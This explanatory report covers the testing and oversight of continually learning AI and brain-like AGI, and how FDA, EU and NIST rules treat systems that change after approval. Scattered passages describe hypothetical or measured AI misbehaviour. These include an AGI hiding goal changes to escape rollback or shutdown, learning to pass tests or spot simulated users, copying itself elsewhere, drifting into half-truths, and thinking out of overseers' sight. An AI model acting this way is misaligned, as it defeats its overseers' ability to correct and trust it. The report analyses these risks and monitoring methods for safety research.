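They therefore summarize the state in a behavioural profile, much as psychologists summarize a person by personality traits. The profile covers capabilities, such as how far ahead the system can plan, and propensities, such as how readily it refuses a request. It leaves out the particular facts the system has memorized and its tools and permissions. Two equally honest assistants could have the same profile even if only one knew a bank's password, so evaluators would have to track these facts, tools and permissions separately.

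A system's profile changes as it learns, so evaluators would have two goals. The first is to map the profiles the system can reach, including how likely ordinary use is to produce a bad one and how easily an attacker could produce one. The second is to forecast how a particular copy's profile will change, early enough to intervene. Pacchiardi and colleagues think mapping matters most for addressing drift in ordinary use, and forecasting matters most for detecting an attack in progress.

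To draw the map, evaluators would run many copies of the system through long series of sessions in sandboxes, which are closed test environments. They could script the sessions, use simulated people who react to what the system does, or let the system choose its own next task. At regular intervals they would pause each copy's learning, measure its profile with ordinary safety tests, and then let it continue.

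These runs would also supply training data for a predictive monitor. Each example would combine the system's state at one moment, the experiences that followed and the profile that evaluators measured afterwards. The monitor would learn to predict the profile from the state and the experiences. Long-range forecasts would be harder, because the system's actions affect its later experiences.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tried part of this on a small scale. Their agents could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools, but not their weights. Each agent learned from five ordinary personal-assistant tasks. The researchers then switched off its learning and gave the same five safety tests to it and to a matching agent that had never learned. One agent had built a tool that left private details in a document unless asked to remove them.

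The agents that had learned completed more of the test tasks (47% compared with 36%), but they failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the matching agents that had not learned failed none. These safety results exaggerate the difference, because the researchers searched for sequences in which only the learning agent would fail. Across all the task versions tried during the search, learning agents failed 32% of attempts and the others 24%. These figures are a better guide to the size of the effect, although the search influenced them too.

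### Limits on forecasting

Weather forecasters know the equations that govern the atmosphere, yet small errors in measuring today's weather ruin any detailed forecast for next month. Learning may be chaotic in the same way. Suppose a tiny difference δ between two states doubles over every period *T*. It then reaches a size that matters, Δ, after

*T* × log₂(Δ/δ)

If differences in the system's state double every week and a monitor can measure that state to within a thousandth of the difference that matters, the monitor's forecasts are useful for about ten weeks. Measuring ten times as precisely adds only about three weeks.

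Learning may also settle into one of several stable patterns, called attractors. An AGI might settle into candour if its first employers reward it and into evasiveness if they don't. If every simulated employer rewards candour, the AGI will become candid in every simulation, and evaluators will never see the other pattern. No number of good runs can therefore prove that there is no bad attractor. An attacker could also look for unusual experiences that push the system into a state the evaluators never tested.

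Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest choosing designs that avoid these problems, such as a contractive learning rule, which makes copies in different states more alike when they have the same experiences. The simple rule for updating values is contractive. With a learning rate of 0.1, each identical reward shrinks the gap between two copies' values by 10%, and after 44 rewards less than 1% of it is left. This makes the copies easy to forecast, but it also erases the effects of a good upbringing. The gap may still grow if the copies choose their own experiences.

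Developers could also let a system learn only while forecasts stay reliable, or pause or reverse its learning when the monitor can no longer track it. It is harder to judge how giving the system curiosity would affect testing. Curiosity would make the system less predictable, but during testing it could also lead the system into bad patterns that evaluators would otherwise miss.

In response to objections, Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that filtering a system's outputs may not be enough, because a filter may miss abilities that the system acquires later, or catch them too late. They also argue that fine-tuning and attacking a model before release, which developers already do to explore its possible behaviours, ignores information about how people will actually use it. Researchers can rerun every test on a narrow learning system after each learning step, but a general-purpose system has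 too many possible tasks and too many copies for that.

They accept that it may be impossible to design a general-purpose learner without chaos or multiple attractors, and they think only experiments can settle the question. This possibility is especially serious for a brain-like AGI, which Byrnes expects to keep inventing new fields. A system that always converged on the same state would be easy to forecast, but it might not be able to do that.

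### What 300 safe lives would prove

Suppose developers simulate 300 life histories and none of them ends in a serious failure. If each life has the same independent probability *p* of failing, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

If the failure rate were above 1%, 300 lives would all be safe less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be zero, but 300 safe lives are also compatible with a rate of nearly 1%, which would mean about 100 failures among 10,000 deployed copies. When a large number of lives are all safe, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of lives.

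| Simulated lives, all safe | Upper bound on failure rate | Average failures this allows among 10,000 copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

If one failure could be catastrophic, developers would need results like those in the last row. A single failure among 300 lives would raise the first bound to about 1.6%.

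Even these bounds are optimistic. If the 300 lives are minor variations on ten scenarios, and the variations make no difference, the developers have effectively tested only ten lives and the bound is 26%. If their tests catch only half of all failures, the bound on the true rate doubles to 2%. Lives that last six months are also evidence only about the first six months. If the risk stayed constant, which it might not, the bound for two years would be about 4%.

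The calculation also assumes that the simulated lives are a fair sample of real ones. Suppose 2% of real jobs reward half-truths, as the earlier sales job did, but none of the simulated jobs do. Then 200 of the 10,000 copies will work in a kind of job that the developers never tested, however many lives they simulated.

### Why a realistic life is hard to simulate

The most realistic tests of current models use records of real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing an older model's last reply from a recorded conversation and having a new model write a replacement. OpenAI used this method to predict how often its models would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about 10.

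The method can't measure behaviour rarer than about once in 200,000 messages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million (the chance is about 10%). Rates of bad behaviour also often varied more during one model's release than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this.

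These predictions concern one reply at a time. Developers can't replay a whole life this way, because once the new system acts differently from the recorded one, the people in the recording are no longer responding to what it did.

Simulated people can respond to whatever the system does, but today's versions are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people, all playing customers in 165 customer-service tasks. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to human behaviour, real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best model scored 76.0. The simulated customers gave all their information at once and rarely complained about the agent's mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

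Differences between simulated and real users matter more for a learning system than for a frozen one, because a learner's experiences also shape its values. CodeBot's refusals weakened because users argued with it, but Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users seldom push back and give more positive feedback than real people do. If that feedback were part of an AGI's reward, its values would develop differently in the simulation than at work.

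Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer. Tests with simulated customers understated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were especially poor substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

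Simulating months of experience is harder still. Researchers already generate long histories, but to test memory rather than safety. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) uses 909 artificial histories, each covering about two to four years. The paper explains that privacy limits the collection of real histories, and that even a long one contains few of the contradictions and temporary changes it studies. *LifeBench* (2026) reduces the time needed to generate a year of one person's history from 58 hours to 8.

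Someone also has to check that each history makes sense. A history with 1,000 events has almost 500,000 pairs of events that could contradict each other. In the pilot study for *DynamicMem* (2026), checking one simulated user by hand took over five hours. At that rate, checking 30,000 lives would take one person about 75 years of full-time work.

Even a consistent artificial history might not resemble the one a system would build for itself. In the Redwood Research essay on how values spread, Alex Mallen argues that developers could make an artificial memory as large as a real one but could not reproduce the long chain of causes behind it. Suppose an AGI notes that a customer disliked hearing bad news. The note makes it pay more attention the next time this happens, and it writes another. After months, it has hundreds of notes about softening bad news, each kept because of earlier ones. Testers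 could write the same notes in advance only if they guessed that its memory would develop this way.

Testers couldn't write a brain-like AGI's history in advance, because the history would be in its weights. They would have to simulate its whole life. At the learning speed Byrnes guesses, six months of experience would take about four and a half hours, but only if the simulation used artificial people, with all their faults.

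### Testing copies that are already at work

Developers could test working copies at intervals instead of simulating a life. If a thorough test costs $10,000 and a company has 1,000 copies, monthly tests would cost $120 million a year, three times the $40 million that Byrnes's example allows for the original upbringing. Mallen adds that the people who could run such tests may be busy with the next model.

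Monthly tests would also leave long gaps. If a copy goes wrong at a random moment, it keeps working for an average of 15 days before its next test. If each test has a 50% chance of detecting the problem, the average delay before detection is 45 days. An AI that talks to 200 customers a day would talk to 9,000 in that time. A copy that had learned how to pass the test could go undetected indefinitely.

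Chan warns that a system that takes the same tests repeatedly may adapt to them, especially if it gets feedback on its performance. For example, if testers correct a copy of the system after it misleads a simulated customer, the copy might learn not to mislead anyone, or only learn to recognize simulated customers. In *SEABench*, Das and colleagues switched off learning during the safety tests and never showed the agents their safety scores.

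A brain-like AGI might be unable to keep track of a long test with its learning switched off, so its behaviour in the test might reveal little about how it normally works. It would be better to copy the AGI, let the copy keep learning during the test, and never put the copy to work afterwards. The working AGI would then have no memory of the test. But if developers correct the working AGI whenever its copy fails, it may still learn to behave well only in the situations they test.

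### Expiry dates, drift limits and triggers

The simplest remedy is to give test results an expiry date. Developers wouldn't need to measure how far a system has changed, but they would need some idea of how quickly similar systems can become unsafe. It would be better to set the limit by number of experiences than by days, because one copy may talk to 200 customers in the time another talks to two. The first period should probably be short, since the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested changed most near the beginning. An expiry date would still be a poor guide for any particular copy, because a week of corrupting experiences can change it more than an uneventful year.

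The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests a drift limit, which would require a system to stay within some measurable distance of its tested state and to be retested if it moved too far. Nobody yet has a measure of distance that reliably tracks danger. The distance between the old and new weights isn't a good enough measure, because the damage depends so much on the direction of the change.

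Comparing outputs seems more promising. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *p*(*y*) ln[*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)]

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the tested system gives answer *y* and *q*(*y*) is the probability that the present system does. Suppose the tested system refused requests for malware 99.9% of the time and the present one refuses 99% of the time. It now complies ten times as often, but *D* is only about 0.007. If the system instead begins 80% of its answers with a greeting, up from 50%, *D* is about 0.22. By this measure, the harmless change is 33 times as large as the dangerous one.

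Developers could measure the distance between behavioural profiles instead. They would have to decide how to weigh a small loss of honesty against a large gain in hacking skill. They would also have to run the safety tests to find the new profile, so they couldn't use this distance to decide when to run those tests.

Some triggers for retesting don't require measuring how far a system has changed. Developers could retest a copy whenever it starts a new kind of job, gains a tool or permission, or causes a serious complaint. They could also run quick consistency checks every day. Chan mentions metamorphic testing, which checks whether behaviour stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even if the laws have changed since its last test. Similarly, an AGI should give a customer and a manager the same facts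 about a product. This check would catch an AGI that deceived only customers, but not one that told everyone the same lie.

Developers could also limit how much a system can change between tests. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that tests before release will be good enough for systems that learn only a limited amount and store it as text, since developers can delete the text if behaviour gets worse. A brain-like AGI would have no such limit by default. The essay suggests that companies might mostly use such systems internally and regularly release tested snapshots to the public that learn less on the job. Customers would then use a system much closer to the one tested, but the company's own staff would work with an internal AGI that had kept changing since its last test.

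## Which oversight methods survive when the weights keep changing

Besides testing behaviour, developers train models towards answers that people prefer, look inside their networks and read their written reasoning. Like behavioural tests, these methods work best on a finished model, but they depend on fixed weights in different ways.

### Preference training that never finishes

In preference training, people compare a model's answers, and a second network learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Developers then train the model to give answers that this network scores highly. They do this near the end of training, so no later training undoes it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the "last-mover advantage". A system that keeps learning on the job loses this advantage, because that learning comes after preference training.

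Developers could respond by repeating the training. The same essay suggests that companies might require this training for as long as a system is in use. It cites a protocol from Jackson and colleagues (2026) in which a model gets a little character training each day before returning to work. Developers could also use these sessions to correct a newly discovered failure quickly.

A little training may not be enough if the AI's job rewards the opposite behavior. In the earlier sales example, frank answers to customers earn nothing, and the AI comes to value half-truths at up to 0.6. Suppose developers add refresher lessons in which honesty earns 1. Under the simple update rule, the average value of honesty settles at the fraction of its honest answers that the AI gives in lessons. If the AI gave customers 200 frank answers a day, it would need more than 300 lessons a day to keep that value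 above 0.6. Fewer would be enough if each lesson changed the AI's values more than a conversation at work did, but then a mistake in a lesson would do more harm.

The lessons would need new human judgements too, because the network that predicts people's preferences has learned from one version's answers and may misjudge a later version's unfamiliar ones. Rating 100 new answers a day for each of 1,000 copies would take 100,000 human ratings a day. An AGI might also learn to distinguish lessons from work, and value honesty only in lessons.

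Filtering training data has a similar weakness. Developers can leave out dangerous material, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, and a frozen model can absorb only a limited amount of it later through its context window. A system that keeps learning could study that material after release. Developers could filter the new data it learns from, but an attacker could supply the material in small pieces that each look harmless.

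### Why a map of the network goes out of date

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal activity means. One tool is the probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's activations to estimate, for example, whether a request is harmful. Another is the sparse autoencoder, which gives researchers a dictionary of the network by breaking its activity down into many "features", ideally one for each recognizable concept.

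The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that interpretability tools could succeed where behavioural tests fail. If 50 features produce a system's refusals, developers could check those 50 after every batch of updates instead of trying many prompts. They might notice a feature weakening before the system's behaviour changed. But current methods describe a network at one moment, so the Initiative calls for "differential interpretability", which would determine whether a feature had survived the last million updates.

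Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, explain what can happen to a feature as a network learns. They treat it as an arrow in the space of possible activations, whose length shows how strongly the network represents the feature. Learning can turn the arrow or change its length. If a probe keeps looking in the old direction, it will misread a feature that is still intact, and researchers can fix this by realigning the probe. The damage is worse when features start to overlap, because later layers can no longer separate them cleanly. Masip and colleagues measure how much of the layer's capacity feature *i* has to itself with

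*C*ᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

where φᵢ is the feature's arrow and the sum covers every feature in the layer, including *i*. Suppose a layer represents only honesty and tact, with arrows of length 1. If they are at right angles, honesty has a *C* of 1. If learning brings them to within 60 degrees of each other, this falls to 0.8, and if the honesty arrow then shrinks to half its length, it falls to 0.5.

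In their simplified model, old features change least when a new task doesn't use them, and most when the task uses them in a conflicting way. A sales job that rewards half-truths would be close to the worst case, because it constantly uses what the AI learned about honesty in childhood and rewards the opposite.

Masip and colleagues track features as a network learns by using a crosscoder, which builds one shared dictionary of features for several versions of the network. They demonstrated it on an image network that learned its categories in stages. Researchers would have to keep adding versions for a system that never stopped learning.

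### How long probes and dictionaries last

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the largest test so far of whether old probes still work on updated models. Duan trained probes on two open language models, then updated the models in 12 ways without changing the probes, which gave 2,520 usable comparisons. He scored each probe on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Compressing the weights to save memory cut a probe's score by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. The table combines all the updates.

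| What the probe detects | Score fell by 0.05 or more | Score ended below 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal information | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful requests | 36% | 4% |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | 4% |
| Requests a model should refuse | 8% | 0% |

New probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. In a smaller set of tests, Duan repaired all 111 probes that needed it by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any new labelled examples. He recommends rechecking probes after every fine-tuning. A brain-like AGI would have no separate fine-tuning stage to prompt a recheck, so developers would need to realign its probes on a schedule.

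Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports better results. He trained probes on four base models to recognize unsafe requests, then used them on models derived from those bases. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' scores on the main set of questions changed by −0.011 to +0.027. Duan used the same set for his refusal probe, the most durable of his four, so the two studies may not conflict. But *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports score drops of about 0.08 to 0.10 on the same questions after one small model had refusal training.

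A probe that survives one update may not survive hundreds. If an update did nothing but turn the direction a probe reads by an angle θ, the probe would keep cos θ of the separation between the two groups, which is 0.82 at 35 degrees. If every update turned the direction by 35 degrees, each time unrelated to the earlier turns, the share would fall to about 0.37 after five updates and 0.14 after ten. This may be too pessimistic, since Tsatsos's probes kept more than the formula predicts. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) is also encouraging. It found that a probe from an early stage of one model's training still worked on a version more than six times as far into training, predicting whether the model would answer correctly with a score of 0.74. That is well above guessing, but too low for a safety alarm.

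Dictionaries also go out of date as the weights change. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models for five rounds, each time on text written by the previous round's model, and compared them with models trained on ordinary text for just as long. The original dictionaries fitted the self-trained models worse with each round, and in the larger model the fit worsened most in the deepest of the three layers examined. Retraining the dictionaries mostly restored the fit, but in the smaller model, information once concentrated in a few features was now spread over many. A retrained dictionary could therefore describe an AGI's activity accurately even though its feature for honesty had become much less informative.

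If Gupte and colleagues are right, measuring a model's changes with a fixed, old dictionary becomes less reliable as the model moves away from its starting point. *From Weights to Features* (2026) uses such a dictionary to measure how far each feature moves as a language model learns new tasks. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks a model's drift from its starting point to predict emergent misalignment, and includes a frozen dictionary among the measures it compares.

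Byrnes supports interpretability research but doubts that it can make a brain-like AGI safe by itself. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* points out that some of what an AGI knows may be impossible to put into words, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming. Even if each entry in the world model made sense after careful study, there would be millions of them, and studying one million at an hour each would take one researcher about 500 years of full-time work. The AGI would also keep learning, so its developers would have to keep pausing it to repeat the analysis, and a less careful company could overtake them by letting its own AGI run.

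Automatic realignment weakens this objection for signals that developers already know how to find, but it doesn't help with a recently invented concept that nobody has a probe for yet.

### Reading what the system writes

Many language models reason in writing before they answer, and some agents also keep notes. A model with frozen weights has to write down a new conclusion to use it tomorrow, which gives overseers a chance to read it. A system that keeps learning can store the conclusion in its weights without writing it down.

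Written updates are easier to check and undo than changes to the weights. Developers can delete a harmful note, but according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, nobody knows how to reliably remove the same lesson from the weights. Developers can also filter what an agent has chosen to keep, which is more informative than a list of everything it has seen. But *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an agent with an unreadable memory might think at length without producing any text, by writing to that memory and reading it back.

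Developers of a brain-like AGI could ask it to write down each lesson before the lesson entered its weights. They could read these lessons and still not know what the AGI had learned from them. For example, anyone could have read the insecure code that Betley and colleagues trained models on, but few people would have predicted that it would cause emergent misalignment. The AGI could also leave things out of its written lessons.

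More generally, a monitor that developers have calibrated on one version of a system may misjudge later versions.

### Pausing and rolling back

Developers can pause a learning system or restore an earlier snapshot. A pause gives them time to investigate, but the AGI does no work in the meantime. If they stop only the learning and let the AGI keep working, it will have something like the amnesia Byrnes describes.

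Restoring a snapshot removes a bad change even when nobody understands the change, but it also removes everything else the system has learned since the snapshot was saved. Suppose developers save a snapshot every 30 days and discover a problem that began 45 days ago. The newest snapshot from before the problem could be 75 days old. At the learning speed Byrnes guesses, 75 days of full-time study would equal about 200 years of human experience.

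They could try to recover the useful part by replaying the AGI's later experiences to the restored copy, leaving out the harmful ones. This would require a detailed log of what the AGI had learned and when, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommends keeping. Finding the harmful experiences would be hard if the change came from thousands of small ones. If the restored copy goes back to the same job, it may change in the same way again. A rollback also can't undo what the AGI has already done, such as sending copies of itself elsewhere.

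Rolling back is a version of what Byrnes calls the "usual agent debugging loop", in which researchers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they dislike the result, change something and try again. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* predicts that this will work well until an AI is good enough at planning to foresee its own shutdown and work around it. An AGI that expects its developers to roll it back to an old snapshot could hide the change in its goals until they were no longer able to restore the snapshot.

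### Giving an earlier snapshot a veto

Byrnes has also suggested periodically starting up an earlier snapshot of the AGI and letting it veto some of what the later AGI does. The snapshot would understand the AGI's way of thinking better than a person could, and developers would already have tested it. He calls this a reasonable idea, and maybe a good one, but objects that the later AGI might trick or manipulate the snapshot. He also notes that the later AGI might have changed for the better, in which case the snapshot would hold it back, much as a naive younger self might.

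The age of the snapshot affects both problems. A snapshot from two years ago has values that developers have studied for a long time, but it may lack the concepts it needs to understand a new plan, and learning them might change its values. Last week's snapshot would understand nearly everything but share nearly all of the drift. Having each week's version approve the next doesn't solve this. Like Gandhi with his pills, each version might accept a 1% loss of honesty, and about 41% would be gone after a year.

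An old snapshot's veto would probably work best on actions that even the snapshot can understand, such as the AGI copying itself to another computer or changing its own learning rates. Developers could also have a veto alert a person, rather than treating it as final. The later AGI could then argue that its values had improved, though the person would have to judge whether the argument was honest.

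### The part that stays fixed

The steering subsystem would be the one component of a brain-like AGI that its developers could read at any time. Its code, unlike the world model, would not change as the AGI learned. The subsystem could log every reward it gave and the signals that led to each one.

Those signals would come from learned predictors like the one that forecasts a sweet taste when a person thinks of cake. Byrnes calls them Thought Assessors, and developers could choose what they predict. One might estimate whether a plan involves the AGI being honest, and another whether the plan would get the job done. He also imagines 30,000 assessors, one for each word in the dictionary, that would show what a thought was about without affecting the reward. He calls this "ersatz interpretability", since it covers only the questions that developers thought of in advance.

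The log could also show which drive makes a plan attractive. If the AGI keeps a separate value estimate for each drive, developers might see that a plan appeals to it mainly because of curiosity, even if they can't follow the plan. They could then change how much each drive counts, with immediate effect. In this example, two assessors score two plans for answering a customer.

| Plan | Gets the job done | Honest | Total if honesty counts for 20% | Total if honesty counts for 50% |
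| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-truth | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Frank answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Raising the weight on honesty makes the AGI prefer the frank answer immediately, without retraining, just as nausea makes cake unappealing. Byrnes would rather not simply add the scores, because an excellent result could then make up for a very low honesty score. The code could instead reject any plan whose honesty score fell below a minimum.

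All of this depends on learned assessors. The code that rejects a plan if its honesty score is below 0.5 can stay the same for ten years while the score comes to measure something else. If developers freeze the honesty assessor, it may stop tracking honesty as the AGI's concepts change, as the frozen value function did in the earlier example. Someone has to keep supplying correct answers if the assessor continues to learn. Byrnes suggests having the AGI watch labelled videos and rewatch them occasionally as its world model grows.

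A labeled video of Alice deceiving Bob may teach the AGI to dislike deception by anyone, when developers want it to dislike being deceptive itself. Disliking all deception could give it a reason to take control of people to stop them from lying. Developers could label the AGI's own actions instead, but that brings back the earlier problem of teaching it not to get caught.

An AGI that searches for high-scoring plans will also tend to find plans that the assessor scores too highly by mistake. If it considers 1,000 dishonest plans and the assessor mistakes 1% of them for honest ones, about ten will pass.

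Experiments with language models suggest that using an internal signal in training need not destroy it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models against probes that detect harmful content, and found that a new probe could still separate harmful from harmless examples almost as well as before. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that whether the original probe remained useful depended on the training method, but retrained probes recovered high accuracy. But retraining a probe requires examples that people can label correctly, which is much easier for toxic language than for the honesty of a plan based on science only the AGI understands.

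Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that simple code could at least detect when an AGI's concepts were breaking down. For example, an assessor might become very uncertain, or two assessors that normally agree might diverge. Deciding what to do next is harder. If the code rejects every plan that triggers such a warning, the AGI may do nothing useful, and its developers will be tempted to make the code less strict until the AGI is useful. If the code stops the AGI and asks a person to judge the plan, that person has to understand what the AGI was thinking.

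The steering subsystem also stays fixed only as long as the AGI cannot edit it. Even if its code stays fixed, the AGI's values can change, as the sales example showed. With a log of the rewards in that example, developers might have noticed that half-truths were rewarded more than honest answers before the AI came to prefer them, rather than finding out from customers. But the log would have helped only if something in the system had correctly labelled those answers as half-truths.

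### What a long memory can reveal

Continual learning could also make some kinds of oversight easier. A reader of *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggested that what an agent chooses to remember and pay attention to is probably a richer sign of its values than its answers, and harder to fake. For example, an AI might keep careful notes on which supervisors check its work, but few on what its customers need. It could easily claim to care about customers, but to hide its real interests it would have to stop keeping notes that it finds useful.

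The essay adds that an agent with a lasting memory could explain its past decisions better, because it could remember its actual reasons and, if honest, report them. A language model asked about an earlier answer may no longer have access to the reasoning behind it, so even an honest model may have to guess. Persistence would also let an agent make commitments and build a record of keeping them.

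A long record also helps to expose rare behaviour. As with the 300 simulated lives, if an AI tells half-truths in 1% of its conversations, a record of 300 conversations has about a 95% chance of containing at least one half-truth. Overseers would still have to recognize it.

This evidence would be weaker for a brain-like AGI than for an agent with a text memory, because most of what the AGI remembered would be in its weights. It could keep a diary, but a diary it didn't need would be easier to fake than a memory it relied on to work. A record of past conduct also reflects the values the AGI had at the time. Five years of honest work is good evidence about a person whose values change slowly, but weaker evidence about an AGI that may have learned more in the past month than that person will in a lifetime.

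## How regulators approve systems that keep learning

Regulators have already faced a narrower version of this problem. Makers of medical software want to keep improving it after approval, but applying again for every significant change would be slow and expensive. US and EU law now let makers specify a range of future changes in advance instead. These rules work best for systems with a single task, such as reading scans or ranking job applicants.

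### Medical devices that change according to a plan

In the US, the maker of an AI medical device can include a predetermined change control plan in its first application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). As Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains, the FDA authorizes the planned changes along with the device, so the maker can introduce them later without a new application. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the journalist Anthony Vecchione in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects.

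Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might say that the maker will retrain it on scans from new brands of scanner and test each version on 2,000 scans that weren't used to train it. The maker will release a version only if it detects at least 90% of strokes and wrongly flags at most 10% of healthy patients. A version that passes can go straight to hospitals. But the maker can't use the plan to add tumour detection, because that would change the device's intended use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers labelling and quality control, and explains when a change still needs a new application.

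An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in 2020 to coach medical staff through taking ultrasound images of the heart. By early 2025 the FDA had authorized more than 1,000 AI devices, most of them for medical imaging, but only a small minority had a change control plan. In 2019 the agency wrote that the AI devices it had cleared typically used "locked" algorithms, which always give the same output for the same input. Most later devices seem to have followed this pattern, with the maker doing any retraining and then releasing a new version. A device that keeps learning by itself while doctors use it on patients would be rare, if one exists.

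Small permitted changes can add up. If each version may be up to one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten versions could lose ten points. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon (2021) call this kind of decline "bio-creep". The maker can prevent it by comparing every version with the original.

### What the EU lets a learning system change

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring or manufacturers build into some regulated products. Before selling such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current definition of this term as a change after release that the provider did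 not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that this can cover learning from users. The changes must stay within the limits set by the original risk assessment.

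Those limits leave a lot of room for judgement. CERRE imagines a company that regularly retrains a hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the system's accuracy for different demographic groups may change. Whether this is a substantial modification depends partly on which changes the provider anticipated in its first assessment, so a provider can save itself later work by making that assessment broad. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it can both choose the range of permitted changes and certify that range as acceptable.

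Systems can also become less safe together while each stays within its own range. In another of CERRE's examples, one hospital system estimates how risky surgery will be for a patient, and a second uses this estimate to set how sensitive its alarms are after the operation. An update covered by the first system's plan changes which patients it rates as high-risk. The second system may then miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it. Copies of an AGI that learned from one another could affect each other in many such ways.

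Providers of systems that keep learning must also guard against feedback loops. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires them to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. For example, if a hiring system underrates graduates of one college, few of them will be hired, so the system will get little evidence that it was wrong. The sales AI described earlier was in a similar loop, since its half-truths won approval that taught it to tell more of them. It is unclear whether a regulator would count half-truths as biased outputs.

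None of the requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a delay in writing the technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

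Most systems on the market before these dates will have to meet the requirements only if their designs change significantly afterwards. This could create a loophole for a brain-like AGI. Its learning algorithm and reward function could stay the same for years while its knowledge and values changed, and its provider could argue that its design had not changed.

### NIST's case for continuous monitoring

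In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argued that developers should replace "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. It based this on a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, about guardrails, the rules and filters that stop an AI system from responding to forbidden prompts. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth.

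The proof requires a measure of how complicated a prompt is. A prompt is complex if every program that prints it is longer than *n* bits. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, some of them must be complex.

A program could search through all possible proofs until it found one showing that some forbidden prompt is complex, and then print that prompt. It would need some fixed code, plus about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*. If the fixed code takes 1,000 bits and *n* is 2,000, the program is about 1,011 bits long. If the search succeeded, this program would print a prompt that no program shorter than 2,000 bits can print, which is a contradiction. So the search can never succeed, and there are facts about forbidden prompts that no checker can verify.

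NIST concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, but the argument doesn't prove this. The unverifiable facts are about the lengths of programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing how complex it is. A guardrail that blocked everything would stop every attack, though it would make the system useless. The practical evidence for NIST's conclusion is stronger. People can phrase the same harmful request in endless ways, and nobody can test every prompt that fits in a large context window. Vassilev also cites experiments in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

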